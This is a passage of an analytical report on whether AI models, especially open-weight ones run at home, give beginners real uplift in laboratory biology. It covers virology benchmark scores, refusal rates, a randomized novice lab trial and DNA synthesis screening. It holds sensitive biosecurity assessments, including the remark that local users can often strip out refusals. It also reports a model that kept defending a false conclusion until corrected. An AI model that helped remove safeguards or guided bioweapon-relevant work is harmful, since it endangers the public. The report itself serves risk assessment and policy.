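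Size is only part of the explanation. Qwen3.5's 397-billion-parameter version scored −30, 12 points better than the small version but still 20 points behind GPT-5. Alibaba may have trained both on less factual material, or done less to stop them guessing. However, according to the written version of Osman's talk, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B still beats the newer, smaller Qwen3.6-27B on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, though it does worse on coding.

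A laboratory guide also needs to interpret images, and small models seem to lose less of this ability. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about pictures and diagrams, Qwen3.5 27B scored 75% and Gemma 4 31B scored 73%. Three months later, the best large models in Moonshot's comparison scored 81–83% without extra tools. The test uses still images, however, so it doesn't measure how well a model can follow a beginner's moving hands.

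A model doesn't need every fact in its weights if a program can search a collection of documents for relevant passages and give them to the model along with the question. A book of plain text takes up about 1 MB, so a disk big enough for Kimi K3's weights could hold more than a million books. Searching the web is easier and more up to date, but it sends the person's questions to somebody else's server, which gives up part of the privacy of a local model.

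Knoop and Holtmann found that home hardware can handle this kind of work, in tests with prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. But the RTX 5090 started answering 21 times faster than the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti, and they recommend a high-end card for anyone who needs quick answers from long documents. They used artificial prompts to measure speed, so the results don't show how much a small model's answers improve when it has the right documents.

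Stored documents should restore most facts that somebody has written down clearly. They help less when the model fails to detect that it lacks a fact, because then it won't search for it. They also can't supply the judgment that even frontier models often lacked in the LabBench test.

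## How well models answer laboratory questions

The best AI models now answer written questions about laboratory problems better than almost any specialist who has taken the same tests. Open-weight models also beat typical specialists by a wide margin. But the tests measure only the quality of the answers, and a beginner needs more than good answers to do laboratory work.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

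The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) explains that the developers worked with 57 expert virologists to produce the test's 322 multiple-choice questions. Many of the questions came from practical problems the experts had run into in their own experiments, and many include pictures. The developers tried to make the questions hard to answer with a web search.

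Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to the test's announcement, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%, which put it ahead of 94% of the virologists.

Scores on this kind of test look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time would get a six-statement question right only about 22% of the time (0.78 to the power of 6). Someone who judges each correctly 87% of the time would score about 43%. So o3 could score twice as high as the average expert without knowing nearly twice as much.

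o3 wasn't the first model to pass the typical expert. AI Frontiers reports that the older GPT-4o did better than 53% of the virologists, and o1 did better than 89%. Both had been available to the public for months before anyone made this comparison.

### Scores in 2026

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter turned off. The model scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than o3 and every expert who had taken the test.

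SecureBio now has three similar text-only tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that especially worry biosecurity experts. World-Class Biology (WCB) requires written answers about things that only a handful of specialists know, and graders check each answer against a list of points it must or must not contain.

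| Test | Typical expert | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| MBCT | About 33% | 56% | 60% | Not reported |
| HPCT | About 31% | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| WCB | About 14% | 53% | 68% | 62% |

The June scores come mostly from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and the September ones from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes SecureBio's results. The scores for Astra are "refusal-corrected", meaning they leave out questions the model refused to answer. This can make models hard to compare. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused more than 90% of the HPCT questions, so its high score on the rest is weak evidence of how well it would do on the whole test.

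Astra's VCT score was the highest SecureBio had seen, but its HPCT score was about the same as its predecessor's and its WCB score was lower. HPCT scores have barely changed since April. The remaining questions may require knowledge the models lack, or they may be ambiguous or have disputed answers. In either case, the HPCT no longer separates the best models well.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, calculated the same way as Epoch's general index. Scores have clearly risen over successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than older ones from the same company, but only because they refuse more of the questions.

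### What a good score leaves out

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that these tests are more useful when models fail them. A model that can't answer the questions probably won't help anyone much in a laboratory, but good answers don't show that a model would help.

One reason is that an expert has already put the relevant details into the question, as with any exam. Most of the tests also list the possible answers, while a person with a failed experiment needs the model to come up with them.

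OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench avoids the second problem. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used, including details that aren't available online. They then introduced realistic errors and described the failed results, which produced 156 questions with short written answers. The 80th-percentile score among the 12 experts OpenAI tested was 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if refusals are excluded, which implies that it refused about a quarter of the questions. OpenAI thinks this test may be close to saturation too, and is considering retiring it. The test gives better evidence of practical knowledge than multiple-choice questions do, but an expert still had to describe each failure.

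Real projects also involve a series of problems. If a project has ten problems and a model has a 90% chance of solving each, it will solve all ten only about 35% of the time. A person can often try again after bad advice, so the chance of finishing may be higher, but each failed attempt uses up time and material, and a beginner has to recognize that the advice was bad.

Three SecureBio scientists with PhDs spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. In one case the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. But it also sometimes misread papers, and when the scientists questioned one false conclusion, it kept defending the conclusion until someone pointed out the error, which a beginner probably couldn't have done. SecureBio's testers also found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, but that the experts still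 had to make up for its limited judgment.

Models are weaker when nobody has published the answer. OpenAI gave Astra four prediction tasks based on laboratory measurements, and it scored below the company's provisional threshold on all of them. In one task, it received measurements for about half of the altered versions of a well-studied human protein and had to predict how the others would behave. Its best score was 0.40, compared with a threshold of 0.60 and a perfect score of 1. These thresholds are for unusually advanced abilities, well beyond what a model would need to guide a beginner. But someone doing original work at home would sometimes need a model to predict the effect of an untested change, and a high score on the VCT isn't evidence that it can.

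### How developers test their own models

Ho and Berg reviewed how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk as of June 2025. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common of these benchmarks were the VCT, parts of a set of biology research tasks called LAB-Bench, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

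They judged the VCT much more informative than WMDP and LAB-Bench because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to look up. Many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors added to a published protocol, but a person in a laboratory could look up the correct version. Models had already nearly reached the top score on both tests.

Companies revealed much less about their other tests. Anthropic, for example, ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude Opus 4. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and Anthropic would have taken a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. That would mean a score of 125%, but the company didn't explain whether scores could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but they think companies also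 left out harmless ones. They found no published biological risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the last three are known for open-weight models.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked company reports against STREAM, a checklist of what such reports should disclose. For any one test, the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria and the report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23, even counting those met only partly.

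Ho and Berg also noted that none of the tests measured manual skill, and that the tests hardly covered access to laboratories and equipment. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made the possibility plausible enough that Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards.

Models became easier to compare in June 2026, when SecureBio opened a public dashboard with scores for models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures, all run the same way. But better reporting of scores doesn't show how they translate into real-world risk, which SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls an open question.

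### How open-weight models compare

CAISI compared GLM-5.2, an open model, with closed models, though on general science. On FrontierScience, a test from OpenAI, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the closed Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. On GPQA Diamond they scored 91.4% and 92.9%, which is too close to tell the models apart because each score has an error of about two points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower than GLM-5.2 on the same test, at 90.9%.

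On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, Mythos Preview scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. The gap on the two science tests looks small by comparison, but neither has much to do with laboratory work. CAISI used only the olympiad-based, short-answer part of FrontierScience, which, like GPQA, covers physics and chemistry as well as biology.

SaferAI included biology tasks when it tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology, but did not give a separate lag for each field.

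Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the most detailed results. The American company used SecureBio's tests to compare its new open model, Beam, with 12 other open models. The table shows the best open scores alongside SecureBio's results for closed models.

| Test | Best open-weight score | Closed model | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 59% | GPT-5.5, April 2026: 56% | About 3 months |
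| HPCT | 61% | GPT-5.5, April 2026: 65% | Over 7 months, not yet matched |
| WCB | 48% | GPT-5.2, December 2025: 56% | Over 11 months, not yet matched |
| VCT, second version | 56%, text questions only | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 58% | Unclear |

Kimi K3, released in July, had the highest score of any open model on both the MBCT and WCB. On the MBCT, which covers routine methods, it outscored GPT-5.5, which SecureBio had tested about three months before K3's release. K3 still scored lower than a closed model from the previous December on WCB, which tests rare expert knowledge.

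However, the WCB lag depends on how one counts refusals. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions, and its 56% score excludes them. Counting them as failures would lower its score to about 47%, level with Kimi K3. The lower score would fairly measure what an ordinary user can get from GPT-5.2, but it would understate how well the model could answer if it didn't refuse.

The apparent near tie on the VCT is based only on the 107 questions without images. Reflection AI did not use the other 172 questions in the second version, which require images. Those would be more informative about help in a home laboratory, where the model has to look at what the beginner has made.

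Open models seem to lag closed models in common laboratory knowledge by about as much as they do in general, around four months, or slightly less. The lag looks longer for rare expertise, which matches the longer lags on private tests in other fields. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also puts the lead of closed models at around four months, although this may be an estimate of general ability rather than biology.

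These estimates rest on very little data. The tests in the table have between 96 and 200 questions, apart from the VCT, so a gap of four points on the HPCT is only four questions. Reflection AI didn't test Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model by then. It also used three open models to grade the WCB answers, so SecureBio might have given different scores. Scores can also differ between versions of the same model. SecureBio's June report puts GPT-5.5 about nine points below GPT-5.6 Sol on WCB, at roughly 59%, while the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored six points lower than that in April.

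Refusal rates also vary with the method. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) has 398 requests that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b refused 47% of the first group in the paper's tests, the most of any open model tested, but 61% when Reflection AI ran the same benchmark.

In SecureBio's own results for 52 open and closed models, refusal rates for risky requests ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless requests. In Reflection AI's comparison, 10 of the 13 open models refused 36% or less of the risky ones. For a local model, refusal rates matter less than test scores because the user can often remove the refusals.

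Even the weakest of the 13 open models scored 43% on the MBCT and 48% on the HPCT, well above the typical expert's scores. One of the 13 was gpt-oss-120b, whose weights take up about 60 GB at 4 bits. That is too much for one gaming card, but three older cards with 24 GB each could hold them. An enthusiast can therefore already own a machine that answers routine laboratory questions better than a typical expert, at least on written tests. With a model small enough for one card, scores would probably drop most on WCB, because small models retain rare facts least well.

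## What happened when beginners used AI in a laboratory

In the largest public experiment so far, beginners with AI models were no more likely to finish a difficult series of laboratory tasks than beginners with only the internet, though the AI group got further on most of the steps. Very few people in either group finished, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The experiment used models from mid-2025, and newer ones give better advice.

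### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organization Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

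Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff taught them safety but nothing about the equipment. Participants were told only what they had to produce, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed a core series, and the main measure of success was completing all three. One was cell culture, keeping living cells healthy and growing outside the body.

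The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. These included o3 and Claude Opus 4 at the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. All 153 participants had a four-hour lesson on using AI before they were assigned to a group. The internet group's computers blocked AI tools. The staff who measured the results didn't know which group had produced each sample.

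| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value here is the chance of getting a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. The result for regular attenders meets that standard, but the team made many comparisons, and about one in twenty would meet it by chance if AI made no difference. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

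After seeing the results, the team combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have made beginners somewhat less successful, or more than twice as successful. From the same calculation, the team put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86%.

### Why nine completions leave so much open

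Only nine people completed the core sequence, so a little luck could have reversed the result. The AI group would have come out ahead if two more of its members had finished. For the core sequence alone, the data are consistent with anything between AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had expected far more people to complete the core sequence. They planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would do so. In a separate survey, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%.

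Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

But the trial was easily large enough to detect the effect of an AI adviser as good as a specialist. If the models had guided even half of the beginners through the core sequence, about 38 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. Even if AI had multiplied the success rate by 2.6, only about 17% would have finished. So mid-2025 models, used through a chat window by beginners with four hours of training, were well below the expert threshold for this work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly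 says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

By contrast, more than half of the internet group managed cell culture with neither AI nor a teacher, so a model could do little to replace a specialist there.

To measure partial progress, the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

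The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts better can stay ahead for several steps in a row. Still, the result makes it more plausible that some of the AI group ran out of time. The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined person at home could spend much longer.

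### Hands, questions or advice

In written tests, o3 was already better at troubleshooting than almost any specialist. At least three things could explain why this didn't help beginners more: they lacked the manual skill to follow good advice, they asked the wrong questions, or the advice was bad.

The best evidence that the beginners lacked manual skill is that both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach some skills better than reading text. The beginners also did so badly at a warm-up exercise in basic bench skills that the organizers relaxed the passing standard on the second day.

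However, beginners did far better at cell culture than at the other two core tasks, even though the researchers had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. If manual skill had been the main obstacle, cell culture should have been one of the worst results.

There is some evidence that people didn't get the most out of the models. Participants sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, but did worse than the models alone.

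On the other hand, people who used AI more, or sent it more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This doesn't rule out poor questioning, since someone who is stuck may ask more questions than someone who is doing well, and a long conversation can be full of bad questions.

The participants' opinions fit the third explanation, bad advice. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think the models were helping them less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the AI group was probably disappointed with the models and not just with the work.

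### Checking the advice

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the policy research organization RAND, published a new analysis of the trial's records. They examined one core task in which participants had to choose the right parts from a list of 17, pick a method for joining them, and do the work at the bench. It was the only one of the five tasks in which the internet group succeeded more often, even though AI should have been most useful there because participants could make both choices on a computer.

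The original analysis suggested that choosing the right materials was easy. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, it counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 people in the group finished the task, so most seemed to have failed during the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several parts, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' laboratory notebooks and found that 27 people had used the wrong parts in their last attempt, and another four had used the right parts with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

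Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked. The other 17 had a workable plan, so manual skill, bad luck or a lack of time mattered too.

A rough calculation suggests that better advice on this one task might have doubled the number of people in the AI group who completed the whole core sequence, from four to about eight. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. The calculation assumes that a third of those 25 would then have completed the whole sequence, the same proportion as in the trial.

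This would have doubled the success rate but still left almost nine in ten people without a finished product. The estimate may be too high, because people who chose well were probably also better at lab work. But it doesn't include any gains from better advice on the other tasks.

Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a beginner would need less skill to get good advice from them. This is a good reason to expect a larger benefit in a new trial.

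It doesn't prove that there would be one. A different answer from the model changes the rest of the conversation, so nobody can tell from old questions how the rest of the project would have gone. The beginner would still have to trust the advice and carry it out. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose a task where they expected AI to be especially useful, so advice about problems at the bench may have improved less. Their count of bad plans covers only the AI group, so it can't show how many people would have chosen a better plan without a model.

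### How much practical knowledge a beginner lacks

Researchers have distinguished three types of tacit knowledge, according to Jia and colleagues, the SecureBio scientists who call the tacit-knowledge barrier a myth. Weak tacit knowledge is judgment that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as muscle memory. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group of people who coordinate their expertise.

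AI can most easily supply the weak kind of knowledge, because someone can put it into words. A person still has to practice a physical movement themselves, though AI can explain how. Communal knowledge may be the hardest to replace. In the Soviet anthrax case, a production plant succeeded only after the original team came to work beside its staff.

Jia and colleagues think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn and whether a particular project requires it. The table lists their estimates alongside other evidence.

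| Skill | Time to learn, according to SecureBio | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Most beginners in the Active Site trial succeeded at cell culture |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | About 6% of beginners completed the core sequence in eight weeks |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months | Leading models beat most specialists on written troubleshooting questions |
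| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | The Soviet plant needed three more years even after the experts' visit |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | AI agents met at most 41% of the criteria when choosing the next experiment |

The last figure comes from LabBench, in which Reilly and colleagues tested a closely related skill. They write that only human experts can reliably choose the experiment that will test an idea fastest. AI is therefore weakest at roughly the skills that beginners take longest to learn.

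Jia and colleagues argue that basic laboratory skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. The scientists add that instructions are easy to find and that many procedures tolerate mistakes. They conclude that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defense against misuse, since some harmful projects wouldn't need skills that take years to learn.

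But nearly all of these students had help, because universities and competition teams have instructors, working equipment and other students to ask. Their experience shows that people can learn quickly with a specialist nearby, but the forecast is about people who have only a computer. The Active Site trial tests that situation better, and more than nine in ten of its participants failed to complete the core sequence.

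SecureBio could answer that the trial was short. It estimates that someone may need months to learn to carry out a long procedure, and participants had the equivalent of about four working weeks. Both sides could be right if beginners pick up individual skills quickly but struggle to combine them into a project where every part has to work. In that case, inexperience would delay a patient person but not stop them.

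Before the trial's results were public, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons. They based this on examples of what models could explain. The trial is strong evidence against their claim for ordinary beginners using mid-2025 models. It provides much less evidence about people who already had some training, because it excluded them.

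AI seems to help even trained scientists less with laboratory work than with desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this gap, even though researchers use AI a lot. These scientists already have the manual skills, so beginners' lack of them can't be the only reason that good answers don't lead to good experiments.

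### Whether a camera would help

In the trial, the models received only what participants typed or chose to photograph. A beginner who doesn't realize that something looks wrong won't mention it. A camera could remove that problem by showing the model the bench continuously, as the APEX headset did in the Harvard cleanroom, though that system also had expert recordings to work from.

A camera is useful only if the model can interpret its images. This ability is improving fast, judging by Epoch AI's furniture test, on which scores rose from 28% to 80%. In the test, the model has to find a deliberate mistake by comparing a photograph with the assembly instructions.

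The 28% score dates from November 2025, three months after the trial ended. If the trial's models were no better than that at judging laboratory photographs, that would help explain why people who sent more pictures did no better. Even if a camera helped little in 2025, it could help much more now.

Live guidance also has to be fast. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 80%, took a median of about three minutes to answer, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a short machine-written news item. Gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reports that Epoch considers the model too slow for real-time help. Three minutes is fast enough to check a finished step before moving on, but too slow to stop someone who has just picked up the wrong tube.

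Models have done much worse with video. *Flat-Pack Bench*, published in May 2026, contains multiple-choice questions about recordings of people assembling furniture, covering the order of the steps, which parts fit together, and where each piece has gone. People answered more than 94% of the questions correctly and the best AI models about 41%, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. The models had particular trouble keeping track of parts and judging when two objects were touching, both of which matter in laboratory work.

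The models in that comparison included GPT-5, which is more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be smaller now. But a good score on photographs doesn't show that a model can follow a person's hands. Furniture is also easier than laboratory work in one way, because its parts are large and mistakes are usually visible. In a laboratory, the wrong clear liquid can look identical to the right one, so a camera wouldn't reveal the mistake.

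For now, the most realistic visual assistant may be one that checks photographs between steps. It could catch mislabeled containers, missing items and visibly unhealthy cells without following every movement. Someone using an open-weight model would have to wait longer even for this, since open models were about seven months behind on the furniture test.

### Other trials

The UK's AI Security Institute reported more success among beginners in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and described in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure. The institute also found that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at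 troubleshooting.

These findings could be consistent with the Active Site trial. A fivefold improvement in planning can lead to a much smaller improvement in finished work if people then fail at the lab work. Also, seeing some novices succeed with AI doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it. More than half of Active Site's internet group succeeded at cell culture, so a report of one AI user's success at that task could have made AI look far more important than it was.

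Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as pilots with ten or fewer people, or as covering only a short period. Most human studies before theirs looked at planning or finding information and involved no bench work.

AI developers have mainly tested planning too. In Anthropic's 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs who had the model scored an average of 0.64 on written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws that kept them from being fully workable. Nobody in the test had to carry out a plan, but the results are good evidence that AI improves experts' planning. They also fit the idea that people who can recognize bad advice get more out of a model.

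No public trial as large as Active Site's seems to have tested trained scientists in the laboratory, or beginners using an open-weight model. One of the Active Site trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that expert trials would be harder to run because experts are more difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when people are doing original work instead of following established procedures.

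The same author recommends a new large trial about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Finding people who could organize it was a bigger obstacle than money. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way, so even a well-run trial is partly out of date when it ends.

Most of the cost of such a study is fixed, and METR notes that giving participants another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited them. Adding an open-weight model could therefore be fairly cheap, although comparing it properly with closed models would take another group of participants. Testing an open-weight model would also provide the most direct evidence of what someone could do without a developer watching.

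There is another reason to test open models early. METR's proposal assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger. The author says this assumption fails for releases that a developer can't reverse, including open weights. A trial of those models would have to come before release to be of much use.

A new trial could change how much experts worry. The Active Site result surprised most of them and led several to lower their risk estimates somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the study with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They expected the risk to grow much less than the uplift, presumably because causing an outbreak takes more than laboratory skill.

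The 2025 results are probably a better guide to what people can do today with models they run at home than to what they could do with the best closed models. In April 2026, the best models that could run on a home computer were roughly as capable as GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial. They were worse at recalling facts, however, which could matter a great deal when choosing laboratory materials. Someone who relied on such a model alone might do no better than the trial's participants, who also had the internet and a fully equipped laboratory.

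## What a person needs besides advice

A laboratory project also takes space, equipment, materials, money, time and persistence, and a few people need secrecy as well. An AI model can advise on all of these but can't supply them.

How much a person needs depends on the project. The farmer testing soil needs a bench, some second-hand equipment and ordinary supplies, and the computer may well cost more than all of these together. Finding the time is harder. Someone with a job who could spare ten hours a week would need nearly four months to put in the 156 hours that the Active Site trial allowed, and few of its participants finished in that time. A person working alone also has to keep going after repeated failures, and AI didn't make these noticeably less frustrating in the trial.

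"Any determined individual" therefore means fewer people than it seems to. If one adult in five has the space and money for a serious home project, one in ten of those could find the hours for months, and one in ten of those would persist, that leaves one adult in 500. The fractions are guesses, but in the United States that would still be more than half a million people.

For comparison, ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a leaflet from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates that about 100,000 people worldwide could already engineer a pandemic virus. The group was arguing for a new law, so it had a reason to prefer a high number. If the estimate is roughly right, almost no one with the skill wants to misuse it. Nearly all the people who gained the skill from AI would presumably be harmless too, but they could far outnumber the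 people who have it now.

### What amateurs already manage

Amateur biologists are the best harmless test of what people can do without an employer's laboratory. Some work at home, where they can replace many standard supplies. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, mentions that hobbyists routinely share recipes for homemade versions of a common nutrient broth. The SecureBio scientists pointed out that some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

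Others join a community laboratory, such as Genspace, which opened in Brooklyn in 2010. Members typically pay a fee to share equipment, take safety training and work on low-risk projects. This gives a beginner space, equipment and people to ask.

Volunteers in California started the Open Insulin project in 2015 to find a cheaper way to make insulin, and nearly a decade later they still had no product for patients. Insulin is a demanding example, because a medicine has to meet standards of purity and safety that a hobby experiment doesn't. But the volunteers had a shared laboratory, some trained members and plenty of determination, which suggests that an expert AI at home would speed up such a project without making it quick.

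Someone who needs secrecy has to give up much of this help. They can't easily join a shared laboratory, ask other members why an experiment failed, or explain an unusual purchase. A local model would privately replace some of the lost advice, which is probably its most important effect on a person with bad intentions, but suppliers would still see that person's orders.

So far, the suspicious users that AI companies have described already had most of the other inputs. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that Anthropic called these people "working scientists" and didn't assert that they meant harm. But Anthropic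 can see only its own users, so a beginner with a local model would never appear in such a disclosure. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said AI's chief threat was that it makes weapons easier for less-skilled people and states to develop.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is DNA that a company makes to order from a sequence the customer sends. Researchers use it to develop medicines, diagnostic tests and crops. It has become much cheaper. According to IFP, the genetic material for one landmark experiment cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today.

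Screening means checking these orders before filling them. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), from NSCEB, a commission on biotechnology that Congress set up, describes the usual steps. The company, or a specialist firm working for it, checks the sequence for anything of concern and then checks the customer. If both checks are satisfactory, the company makes and ships the DNA. Otherwise it refuses the order and may alert the authorities.

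Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places where someone could try to stop a biological attack, including sales of basic laboratory equipment, and found none as promising. A company that receives an order for DNA can see who is buying and what they want to make, whereas one that sells pipettes learns almost nothing about what the buyer wants to do. Also, only about 200 companies in the world make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

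Checking the sequence costs very little, because free software can do it. Checking the customer has been more expensive, because a person has to look up things like publications and employers. AI can help the people running these checks as well as the people placing the orders. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. On a typical order of $70 to $210, the human check adds 7% to 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2%.

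Screening can also deter people from placing an order at all. IFP compares it to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars were equipped. The comparison is imperfect because car thieves are numerous and mostly want money, while someone planning mass murder may be harder to deter. Still, a person who orders DNA gives their name, address and payment details to a company that may report them.

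### From voluntary checks to law

In the mid-2000s, private organizations developed software for screening nucleic acid orders, which companies could use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Leading manufacturers have screened orders ever since, through an industry consortium with members in America, Europe and China. But a company that screens pays for checks that a less careful competitor can skip, so many manufacturers want the government to make screening compulsory.

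In 2024 the US government made it a condition of its research grants that recipients buy from companies that screened. Suppliers could just declare that they screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace these rules.

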